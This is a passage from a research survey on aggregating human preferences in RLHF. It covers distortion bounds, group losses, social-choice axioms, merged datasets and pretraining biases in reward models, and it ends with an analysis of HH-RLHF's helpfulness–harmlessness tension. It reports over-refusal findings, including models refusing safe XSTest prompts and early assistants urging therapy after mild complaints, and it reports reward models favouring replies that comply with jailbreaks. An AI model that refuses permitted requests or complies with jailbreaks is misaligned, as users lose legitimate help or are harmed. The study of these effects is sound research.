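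If the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can have no upper limit, and Gölz and colleagues show this for any κ. They point out that LMArena's leaderboard fits the same Bradley–Terry model and deliberately shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often, so its ranking may be sensitive to which chatbots are compared with each other.

### The reply: mismatched data

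Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that their exponential example needs candidates very unlike the reference model's own output, so one could object that nobody trains a model on data this strange. They left open the case where the candidates match that output. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues studied it in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) and showed that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch and isn't a basic property of RLHF.

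*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* analyzes RLHF with clipped rewards, which keep scores within a set range. Let B be an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the preference data and its probability under the reference model. For penalty strengths in what the paper calls a representative regime, distortion is of order κB, up to logarithmic factors. When the candidate responses come from the reference model itself, distortion is of order κ, the best growth rate any method can achieve. B grows slowly because it is logarithmic, so a thousandfold difference in probability corresponds to only 6.9. According to the paper's lay summary, the loss from a mismatch is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

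This is a strong reply to the claim that disagreement alone makes RLHF collapse. Its main condition holds when a developer samples both responses from the model about to be trained. It usually doesn't hold for a pooled dataset, because other chatbots or Reddit users wrote the responses. If the model being trained would almost never write a typical Reddit comment, B may be large, but its size has to be measured.

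Several bad cases remain. The κ/2 floor applies to every method when each user gives one comparison. Even with matched data, RLHF's distortion is at least about κ for large κ, so Nash learning is still better by at least a factor of two in the worst case. B is unbounded in the three-response example because the reference model almost never writes the answer that dominates the dataset. The unbounded cases depend on which responses are paired, which a ratio for single responses doesn't describe. The new bound doesn't automatically apply to DPO, because DPO has no separate reward to clip.

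All of these are worst cases over every possible population. Neither side has measured distortion in a deployed chatbot, which would require knowing how much its users value each answer.

### Losses to particular groups

A good average can also hide a bad result for some users. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) tested this with data from a public tasting in which thousands of Americans rated four coffees. They treated the ratings of 3,369 tasters as utilities, simulated one comparison per person for training, and used held-out ratings to measure how well each learned policy served six overlapping groups, defined by things like age, gender and coffee expertise. For each group, they compared the learned policy with the best single policy for that group alone.

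| Policy | Worst-group distortion, coffee | Worst-group distortion, chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Nash learning on everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |

Nash learning raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups. The worst-served group got about 22% less utility than its own best policy would have given it, and less than it would have got from a coffee picked at random. The groupwise method, which has access to group membership and can serve groups differently, avoided most of that loss. Its advantage persisted when the simulated choices were noisy.

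The last column comes from a second study, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" Random choice did badly there, partly because two of the six answers were wrong. So training on everyone isn't always worse for the worst-served group than no training. It depends on whether the options include some that nearly everyone dislikes.

These results are exploratory. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, and picked some because their tastes differed from the average. They didn't test RLHF. But the coffee study shows, with real human ratings, that a method with the best possible guarantee for the population can leave a group worse off than before.

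They also prove that their method can match the κ/2 bound for every listed group at once, and that a group's loss approaches zero when its members share a favourite response that the model can give. An example in the paper shows a limitation of distortion as a measure. If half of users value only the first of two responses and half value only the second, every policy that treats all users alike has an average utility of 0.5. Each such policy therefore has a perfect distortion of 1, although giving each user their preferred response would double the average utility.

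### Is average utility the right standard?

The classic argument for averaging is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. If society's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then society's preferences must be a weighted sum of individual utilities (as summarised by Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, 2026). *The Sign Estimator* (2025) also defends averaging as a consequence of widely accepted axioms, but notes that the theorem concerns lotteries, while its own utilities describe definite outcomes.

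Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights or supply a common scale for different people's utilities. The student-aid example needs such a scale because its conclusion assumes that a low-income student gains ten times as much from the information as a high-income student loses. If each student's better answer instead counts as 1 and the worse one as 0, leaving out the grant averages 0.8 and mentioning it averages 0.2. Most people would accept the tenfold assumption for financial aid, but it is much harder to say who has more at stake when two people disagree about how a chatbot should discuss abortion.

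Majority rule avoids that question. It uses only the information that comparisons provide and counts each person once. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that a model should return the answer most people prefer when one exists, and otherwise choose randomly among answers. They cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies versions of the main conditions of Arrow's impossibility theorem adapted to chance.

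Ignoring the strength of people's preferences also protects against exaggeration. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, when utilities are linear in a fixed set of features, nobody gains by misreporting if a suitable vote decides each choice between two options. The vote has to ignore how strongly people say they feel, since otherwise everyone has a reason to overstate it. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example of the harm this can do, but they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A small group that badly wants help with something harmful could outweigh a large public that mildly objects.

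Majority rule gives a permanent minority nothing, even if the minority needs a lot and the majority would give up little. Averaging doesn't reliably protect minorities either. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but someone who cares about the worse-off half would choose the first. A rule that multiplies utilities instead of adding them would favor the first too, but it would also need more than one comparison per annotator.

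The extreme form of protection is to maximise the utility of whoever does worst, which lets one very dissatisfied person decide the outcome for everyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a more moderate version that maximises average utility subject to a cap on the harm to any person or group. This seems to suit the student-aid case well, since missing out on college money is the kind of harm a cap is meant to limit. Someone still has to decide what counts as harm and how much is too much, and the developer needs to know who belongs to which group.

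*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim et al., 2026) proposes instead that a model's behaviour should be proportional to the preferences in the population, and describes a way to trade this off against picking the majority winner. Under strict proportionality, the admissions chatbot would mention the grant in 20% of replies. Each group would sometimes get the answer it prefers, but chance would determine which students were told about the grant. A random student would receive their preferred answer 68% of the time, compared with 80% under majority rule, and average utility would be 0.42, barely above the 0.40 from never mentioning the grant.

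These compromises are necessary only because every student gets the same policy. A chatbot that could identify low-income students would mention the grant only to them, which would give an average of 0.60.

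## When the prompt lets a model keep both values

The Borda theorem concerns a single prompt where each response's score can be set independently, but merged datasets seldom share prompts. If two datasets with opposite labels have different-looking prompts, a network can learn to favour refusing on one kind and answering on the other, which satisfies both groups of annotators. The labels then conflict only where prompts look alike, and on prompts unlike those in either dataset, they may not determine which behaviour the model favours.

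### One refusal weight or two

In the earlier merger, 90% of dataset A's labels and 30% of dataset B's favoured refusing the same borderline request. Now suppose that A's annotators wrote prompts about weapons and drugs, while B's annotators wrote everyday questions. The datasets are the same size, and every pair compares a refusal with an answer. Let s be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. Let t measure how closely a prompt resembles A's prompts, from 0 for B's prompts to 1 for A's.

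The simplest reward has one weight:

r = w · s

Refusing then scores w higher than answering on every prompt. The best-fitting w is 0.41, the log-odds of the pooled 60%, so the model predicts that 60% of annotators prefer a refusal whatever the prompt. That is 30 percentage points too low for A's prompts and 30 too high for B's. The average loss is 0.673, only slightly better than the 0.693 from predicting 50% every time. If β is 0.1 and the reference model is equally likely to refuse or answer, the trained model refuses 98% of everyday questions, although 70% of B's labels favour answering them.

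A separate weight for the prompt would not help, because it would raise both responses' scores equally. The reward needs an interaction, which is a term that multiplies the response feature by the prompt feature:

r = w · s + v · s · t

The lead for refusing is now w + v·t. Setting w to −0.85 and v to 3.04 reproduces the label shares in both datasets exactly and lowers the loss to 0.468.

| Prompt | Labels favouring refusal | One weight, equal datasets | One weight, B three times as large | With interaction, either mix |
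|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like A's (t = 1) | 90% | 60% | 45% | 90% |
| Like B's (t = 0) | 30% | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| Halfway (t = 0.5) | No labels | 60% | 45% | 66% |

For a halfway prompt, such as a novelist's question about poisons, the interaction model scores refusal 0.67 higher than answering, which is the average of what the two datasets would produce separately. The sizes of the datasets no longer affect the result. If B's labels outnumber A's three to one, a model with one refusal weight switches to favouring an answer, while the interaction model still favours refusal. At β = 0.1, the single-weight model refuses the novelist 12% of the time and the interaction model refuses 99.9% of the time.

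However, no annotator labelled a prompt like the novelist's. The 66% comes from assuming that the lead changes linearly between the two kinds of prompt. A model that switches abruptly at t = 0.8 would fit the labels just as well, and it would treat the novelist's question like an everyday one.

### Shared weights can override unanimous labels

Sharing weights across responses lets a reward model score text that nobody has compared, but the model may then violate unanimous preferences. When each response has its own unconstrained score, Bradley–Terry training satisfies Pareto optimality: if everyone ranks one response above another, it gets the higher reward, because it also has the higher Borda score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that Pareto optimality can fail when the reward has to be linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features. Pairwise majority consistency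 can fail too, even when some linear reward would reproduce the majority's ranking. The proof covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of other convex losses.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) illustrates one obstacle with three responses whose single feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them only in ascending or descending order of that feature. If the feature is length and everyone likes the medium response best, the reward must get at least one pair wrong on which everyone agrees.

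The theorem in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* is more surprising, because it assumes that each annotator's ranking is linear in the features. Any one annotator's weights would then respect all the unanimous preferences, but minimising the loss can still produce weights that violate some of them. In the small version of the construction below, the features are length and information, and every annotator compares every pair.

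| Answer | Words | Information (0–100) | Rank for two thirds of annotators | Rank for the other third | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 300 | 60 | 1 | 4 | 0.81 |
| Medium | 200 | 60 | 2 | 3 | 0.59 |
| Short | 100 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.00 |
| Short, edited | 90 | 11 | 3 | 1 | −0.01 |

The majority cares mostly about information and slightly prefers longer answers, valuing one point of information as much as 20 extra words. The minority cares only about keeping answers short. Editing the short answer removes ten words and adds a point of information, so both groups prefer the edited version. But the fitted reward is lower for the edited version, because removing ten words subtracts 0.021 and the extra point of information adds only 0.008.

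The length weight is this high because the long and medium answers differ only in length, and two thirds of annotators prefer the long one. That pair alone would set the weight at 0.69 per hundred words. The two short answers have nearly identical features, so getting their order slightly wrong adds almost nothing to the loss.

If annotators agreed on every pair, training could keep scaling up a correct set of weights until even the smallest differences counted. Disagreement prevents this because large score gaps on disputed pairs raise the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare the effect to a limited budget. Most of the budget goes to kinds of difference that are common or large, so the model can fail to learn a unanimous preference about a small, unusual difference.

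The original proof uses six responses. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect parameter value in it, but say that the proof works with the correct value.

Halpern and colleagues argue that unanimity matters even though large groups of annotators rarely agree completely, because it is a minimum standard that every standard voting rule meets in ordinary elections. Hollender and Kraiczy also apply the theorem to principles instead of people, treating the rankings by helpfulness and by harmlessness as two votes. This is closer to the case of pooled datasets, which may have only two or three labelling instructions that often favour the same response. A failure of unanimity would then mean that the reward model scores a response above an alternative that is both more helpful and less harmful.

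Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded weights. They tailor each counterexample to a particular model, and the polynomial counterexamples need more responses as the degree rises, from 8 for degree two to 112 for degree ten. The theorem therefore doesn't show that large networks often violate unanimity.

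Changing the data works better, at least in theory. If the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and their feature differences all have the same length, a linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including those on pairs that nobody labelled, though it can still violate majority consistency. A developer could equalise the lengths by rescaling the differences, but covering every direction evenly would be much harder with real text.

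Taking a majority vote on each pair before training protects unanimous preferences when each response can be given any score, but not always when the reward must be linear. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that any linear method can reverse a unanimous preference if it uses only the majority's choice on each pair. The paper's method fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that a linear reward could put there without violating a unanimous preference, and picks the one that wins the most pairwise majority votes. This satisfies both requirements, but only for a fixed list of responses.

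Nasipuri and colleagues instead add an individual correction to each response's linear score and look for the smallest corrections that satisfy the requirements. A new response has no correction, so they train the linear part to depend on the corrections as little as possible, then deploy it alone. On real preference data that recorded who gave each label, this produced only 16% fewer violations than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model.

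### Does a richer representation help?

In practice, developers often train the features along with the reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart study how more detailed features affect a reward model's excess loss, which is how much worse the model does than a perfect predictor of the pooled label shares. They divide this loss into two parts. The *embedding loss* comes from responses that the features don't distinguish. The *agreement cost* comes from label shares that no set of scores can fit, even when the features distinguish the responses. More detailed features lower the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost by revealing cycles.

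In the earlier three-way cycle, two-thirds majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the features can't distinguish A from C, the two must get the same score, which can't reflect the majority preference for C over A. Better features allow separate scores, but the best fit is still an even split on every pair, so the excess loss is about 0.057 per pair in both cases. The better features only move that loss from the first part to the second.

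Dong, Yu and Poupart tested this on simulated data and real preferences, including joke ratings and sushi rankings. The total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, and they conclude that richer representations can make the fit worse. But a reward model with more detailed features can always reproduce the simpler model's scores without using the extra detail, so with unlimited data and perfect fitting, the total can't rise unless something else restricts the scores. The increases probably come from how the experiments fitted or restricted the rewards.

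When datasets are merged, being able to distinguish prompts can clearly help a model. In the refusal example, adding prompt type removed all of the excess loss because each prompt had only two kinds of response, which made a cycle impossible.

### New combinations of prompt and objective

Datasets usually differ in several ways at once, and it isn't always possible to tell from the labels which difference matters. Suppose all of A's prompts mention a dangerous topic and sound hostile, while B's do neither. The interaction weights for topic and hostility must then add up to 3.04, but the labels don't determine how to divide that total. For a polite question about a dangerous topic, the predicted preference for refusal is 90% if all the weight is on topic, 66% if it is split equally and 30% if it is all on hostility. More labels on the same kinds of prompt would not determine the split.

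*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats this as a causal inference problem, because it requires predicting preferences under conditions missing from the data. In HH-RLHF, for example, annotators judged helpfulness on requests for assistance and harmlessness on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the original labels don't show which reply to a provocative prompt is more helpful.

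Siththaranjan and colleagues had already produced synthetic labels for the missing combinations. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these to build six training sets of 30,000 pairs, with equal numbers for each objective. They varied ρ, the share of pairs in which the labelling objective matches the prompt type. At ρ = 1, the combinations are the same as in the original dataset. At ρ = 0.5, the prompt type does not predict the objective.

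Every reward model in the study received the objective as an input, which ordinary pooled data would not supply. The models were small networks trained on fixed embeddings from Llama 3 8B, in three designs:

- *Base* adds the objective to the embedding and computes a single score.
- *Multihead* computes one shared representation of the text, then uses a separate scoring layer for each objective.
- *Adversarial* is the multihead design plus a network that tries to guess the objective from the shared representation. Training pushes the representation to defeat these guesses, which discourages the scoring layers from relying on prompt type.

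The table gives accuracy on unseen pairs. "Matched" pairs have the original combination of prompt type and objective, and "crossed" pairs have the other one.

| ρ in training | Base, matched | Multihead, matched | Adversarial, matched | Base, crossed | Multihead, crossed | Adversarial, crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 0.7 | 62.5% | 67.2% | 67.6% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
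| 0.9 | 64.2% | 67.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 1.0 | 64.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

At ρ = 1, all three designs do little better than chance on crossed pairs. A model told to score for helpfulness still can't do so reliably on provocative prompts, because its training data include helpfulness labels only for ordinary ones. The more elaborate designs do no better than the base model here, so changing the architecture doesn't make up for the missing labels.

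A small amount of crossed data helps the adversarial model a lot. When a tenth of the training pairs (about 3,000) are crossed, its accuracy on crossed pairs rises from 53.5% to 58.9%, more than half the improvement it gets at ρ = 0.5. Its accuracy on matched pairs doesn't fall. The base model gains only one point on crossed pairs.

A developer could copy this by having each dataset's annotators label some of the other's prompts. This would help only if the model is given the instruction that produced each label. Otherwise, similar prompts would have opposite labels, and the outcome would again depend on a vote between them. The experiment doesn't test that case. Its crossed labels are also synthetic, so the results measure agreement with those labels rather than with people. A reward model that could adjust its embeddings might generalise better.

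The same weakness appears without any conflict over values. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar relabelled UltraFeedback pairs with an artificial reward, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in training. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on similar unseen pairs fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. This weakness is a realistic concern because the correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, and a test set drawn from the same source as the training data would hardly reveal it.

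### What the backbone supplies

Where labels don't settle a question, a reward model's answer depends partly on the pretrained model it was built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They compared the scores each model gave to different one-word answers to 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked about the worst thing instead.

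The main comparison was between two groups of words that psychologists use to describe basic human concerns. *Agency* words, such as freedom, success and ability, concern individual goals, while *communion* words, such as love, family and friendship, concern relationships. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing, as they should if the rankings reflect values. The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

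Gemma-based and Llama-based models differ here in degree, since both put love and friendship near the top. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with about four communion words and two agency words for Llama-based models.

Christian and colleagues also tested words for five moral concerns. As answers to "the greatest thing", Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family also ranked the words higher as the worst thing. That looks more like a general tendency to rank certain words highly than a value, so these results are weaker evidence of what the models value.

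The difference between agency and communion exists before any reward training. Christian and colleagues found it in the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assign to the words, in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

To find out whether preference data would remove the gap, the researchers trained reward models from both backbones on the same data with the same settings. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap narrowed early, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. They also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback. The gap was smaller with more data, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely overcome it. The choice of collection made little difference.

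The popular ten-source mixture is more than eight times that size, but two other results suggest that developers may still need to worry. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma model, and its gap with the Llama model persisted at 106,000 pairs. Christian and colleagues also tested Llama and Gemma reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, and still found a striking gap. Those models used a training method designed to preserve the backbone's ability to write text, which may have preserved its values too.

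One-word answers are a narrow test, and the training experiments used only small models and updated only a limited set of added weights, so full training might change more. Larger models alone don't seem to solve the problem, though. When Christian and colleagues compared the word probabilities of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, the Llama model leaned towards "Freedom" and the Gemma model towards "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the difference generally grew with model size. Pretraining may also explain the political lean that other researchers have found in reward models, but this study didn't test that.

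In RLHF, pretraining can therefore affect the result in two ways. The KL penalty keeps the trained model close to its reference model, and the reward model inherits values from its own pretrained backbone, which may come from a different model family. Lowering β, the weight on the KL penalty, weakens the reference model's influence but strengthens the reward model's, because the trained model then follows the reward more closely.

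*Value Drifts* (2025) suggests why preference training often leaves such values in place. In widely used preference datasets, the preferred and rejected responses express similar values, so the labels carry little information about which values to favour. The values a model acquired during supervised fine-tuning mostly survived training on these datasets. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, also found that the choice of base model and pretraining data had more persistent effects on how models balance competing values than the choice of feedback dataset or training method.

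Preference data can still change a model's values when the responses differ enough. *Value Drifts* tested this with synthetic pairs in which the preferred and rejected responses expressed clearly different values. Training on those pairs overrode the values the model had learned in supervised fine-tuning, although the resulting mix depended on the algorithm.

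## Helpfulness against harmlessness

A reward model can satisfy two groups of annotators if their prompts look different enough. Researchers have studied this most closely on HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic built by merging two collections with different labelling instructions. Because the two parts are still separable, anyone can train on either or both and compare the results.

### One dataset, two instructions

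*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audits Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. For the helpful part, crowdworkers asked a model for advice or assistance, then chose the more helpful of two replies, considering quality, completeness and factual accuracy. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, then picked the more harmful reply, regardless of its other qualities. The dataset records the less harmful reply as the preferred one. Anthropic deliberately didn't define harm, hoping for more varied data.

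The helpful part contains about 73% of the pairs. Its conversations are often about cooking, history or holidays, while those in the harmless part are full of slurs and crime. The prompt therefore usually reveals the instruction, which matters because the right behaviour depends on it. Across the whole dataset, Movva and colleagues found that deflecting or expressing uncertainty lowers a response's win rate by 14 points, as much as complying with a violent or illegal request does.

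Bai and colleagues, who built the dataset, reported the first mixing experiments in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Reward models trained on only the helpfulness data or only the harmlessness data did worse than chance on the other, so they tended to prefer the response labeled as worse. Models trained on both did well on each. Across sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, larger models performed better on the mixture and were less sensitive to its proportions. The language models trained with these rewards balanced the two goals less well, and early versions often recommended therapy or professional help to users who had expressed only mild displeasure.

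### When the prompt gives no clue

Siththaranjan and colleagues also began with the original labels, and found that their reward models scored responses to provocative prompts by harmlessness and responses to ordinary prompts by helpfulness. Because they were studying hidden context, they needed data in which the prompt didn't reveal the instruction behind a label. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 used the same instruction as the human annotator, the two agreed 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers.

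They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B into three reward models and tested each on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into complying with a harmful request. Each pair contained a safe reply from either ChatGPT or Claude and a harmful reply from the other.

| Labels used in training | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
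| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on harmlessness labels almost always rejected the harmful reply, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The combined model kept most of the helpfulness accuracy and was near the midpoint on jailbreaks. Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the jailbreak result using the Borda count. A reply that complies with a jailbreak is usually more helpful than a refusal, and it often wins by enough under the helpfulness instruction to outweigh its losses under the harmlessness instruction.

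The 25.1% describes a dataset in which GPT-3.5 supplied half of the labels, so it isn't an estimate of what ordinary training on HH-RLHF produces. Wu and colleagues' HH-RLHF reward model preferred the jailbreak response 46.2% of the time in their own test, so the rate clearly depends on the model and the prompts. The comparison between the three rows is more informative, because the backbone and the test stay the same. (A reward model that represents the disagreement explicitly can lower the rate, as a later section describes.)

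### Three kinds of reward model, task by task

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, went back to the original labels, where the prompt does give a clue. They trained 54 reward models, one for each combination of three datasets (helpful part, harmless part, both), six backbones and three random seeds. The backbones are three versions of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, all of them small; the largest has 1.7 billion parameters.

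They ran every model on 25 tests from three public benchmarks, 17 for helpfulness and 8 for safety. A model passes an item if it gives the right response the highest score. The table shows average accuracy on a selection of the tests.

| Test | Helpful only | Harmless only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, hard (better of two chatbots' answers) | 95.6% | 15.9% | 94.2% |
| MT-Bench, easy (very good answer against very bad) | 79.2% | 36.3% | 72.0% |
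| LLMBar, natural (answer that follows the instruction) | 61.4% | 44.4% | 57.2% |
| LLMBar, adversarial (wrong answer looks attractive) | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |
| Dangerous requests (refusal is right) | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Offensive requests (refusal is right) | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts (refusal is right) | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, safe prompts (answer is right) | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

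The mixed model rarely scores halfway between the helpful-only and harmless-only models, as it would if mixing simply averaged them. On 13 of the 17 helpfulness tests it is within three points of the helpful-only model, and its average over all 17 is 50%, against 51% for helpful-only and 44% for harmless-only. Its safety results vary much more, staying close to the harmless-only model on offensive requests but falling below the midpoint on dangerous ones. One possible reason is that many offensive requests contain vocabulary common in the harmless part of the data, while a dangerous request may read like an ordinary how-to question. The helpful part is also almost three times as large, so the mixed model probably treats requests that resemble both parts like prompts from the helpful part.

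XSTest pairs unsafe prompts with safe ones that merely sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. In the two XSTest rows, the harmless-only model prefers a refusal for both kinds of prompt, and the helpful-only model prefers an answer for both. Averaged over safe and unsafe prompts, these two models are each right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the mixed model is right 75% of the time. Neither single-objective model learned when refusing is appropriate, because neither was trained on labels that rewarded refusing some prompts and answering others.

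Tanwar and Atanasova draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same results. They take the items that at least one specialist gets right and define retention as the share that the mixed model also gets right. Retention averages 0.57 on the helpfulness tests and 0.62 on the safety tests, and they interpret the shortfall as interference between the two objectives. Retention is high for simple cases (0.96 on the hard AlpacaEval pairs, 0.87 on offensive requests) and low for tricky ones (0.24 on the adversarial LLMBar test in the table).

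Retention is a very demanding standard, though. On XSTest, one specialist nearly always favours refusing and the other nearly always favours answering, so one of them is right on almost every prompt. The mixed model would have to be right almost every time to match that. Its retention on XSTest's unsafe prompts is 0.86, the same as its accuracy on them.

The mixed model may score low on adversarial tests because it has lost a bias toward answers that look less helpful. The harmless-only model may have this bias, since it is right on only 18% of the easy AlpacaEval pairs, which compare GPT-4 Turbo with the far weaker Alpaca 7B. A model with that bias would fail on these pairs but pass a test in which the attractive answer is wrong. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest instead that harmlessness training makes a model harder to fool with answers that look helpful but aren't, in which case the low scores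 would reflect lost robustness.

### Weaker margins and larger models

Even when the mixed model chooses correctly, its scores are closer to zero than the specialists' scores. This is probably because the networks can't fully separate the two kinds of prompt, so opposing labels partly cancel out.

Model size seems to matter, as it did for Bai and colleagues. The three SmolLM2 backbones provide the clearest evidence. The loss in the second column below is the difference between the mixed model's accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs and the accuracy of the two specialists, each on its own part of the data.

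| Mixed model's backbone | Loss from mixing (points) | Dangerous requests | XSTest, unsafe | XSTest, safe | Retention, safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 6 | 15% | 70% | 66% | 0.53 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 4 | 36% | 90% | 67% | 0.65 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1 | 69% | 98% | 68% | 0.73 |

The largest model recognises far more unsafe requests without becoming any worse on safe ones. At 1.7 billion parameters, mixing lowers accuracy by about one point. The GPT-2 models lose between three and six points with no clear trend, and results for the largest GPT-2 model vary a lot between seeds. Still, current reward models often have several billion parameters or more, and these results give little reason to expect that mixing would make them much less accurate on the kinds of prompt in HH-RLHF.

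### Neurons that serve both objectives

Tanwar and Atanasova also examined the networks' neurons, the individual units in each layer. A neuron's activation is the number it produces for a given input. For each specialist, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on that specialist's data. Setting these neurons' activations to zero in the harmless-only model cut its accuracy on the safety tests by about 12 points overall, but raised its accuracy on XSTest's safe prompts by 27 points. Much of the model's preference for refusing therefore depends on these neurons.

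The helpful and harmless sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets that had the same number of neurons in each layer. Tanwar and Atanasova put the shared neurons at under 5% of the total. They then switched off different groups in the mixed model:

| Neurons set to zero | Change on safety tests (points) | Change on helpfulness tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.0 | −4.4 |
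| Harmless set only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Helpful set only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

Shared neurons matter most, partly because there are more of them. If two equal-sized sets overlap by 50% (intersection divided by union), the shared group is twice as large as the group unique to either set.

A second experiment tested whether the shared neurons have the same effect for both objectives. The researchers copied activations from the helpful-only model into the mixed model's shared neurons and recorded whether accuracy rose or fell on each test, then did the same with activations from the harmless-only model. They scored a test +1 if both sets of activations moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On the safety tests, the average score was −0.50 for shared neurons and +0.38 for randomly chosen ones, so activations from the two models usually had opposite effects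 on accuracy when copied into the shared neurons.

On the helpfulness tests, the average for shared neurons was −0.04, too close to zero to show much. The evidence for a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is therefore limited to safety decisions in small models. It also doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable, since a network can reuse a neuron and still separate the two cases with others. The 1.7B model's results suggest that larger networks separate them better.

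### What annotators chose as harmless

So far, "harmless" has meant whatever the labels rewarded. To find out what they rewarded, Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 randomly chosen conversations from the harmless part of the data, looking only at the preferred replies.

| Preferred reply | Share | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the request is harmful |
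| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Nonsense, repeats the question, fails to understand |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Complies or insults a group, but less badly than the alternative |

The auditors read the conversations themselves, and only one person judged each, so the exact shares could change with other readers. But the overall picture is hard to dismiss. Annotators had to choose between two replies from early models, and often neither was good, so "preferred" meant only that the other reply was worse.

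Some prompts weren't provocative. One crowdworker asked whether time flows only forward, and another asked the model what it would write if it were eating alphabet soup. These prompts count as much in training as requests about violent crime.

This helps explain the harmless-only model's odd scores. If almost half of the preferred replies are failures to understand, a reward model can lower its loss by scoring incompetent replies above competent ones. The helpfulness data penalise the same failures, so training on both corrects the scoring on ordinary prompts.

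Language models trained on the data show the same pattern. Chehbouni and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies to GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, then trained them with DPO (β = 0.1). They chose older models without extensive safety training so that any refusals would come from HH-RLHF. For each XSTest prompt, they sampled 25 responses and counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry".

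| Model | Training data | Refusals, safe prompts | Refusals, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpful part | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 Large | Both parts | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful part | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Both parts | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful part | 0.1% | 1.0% |
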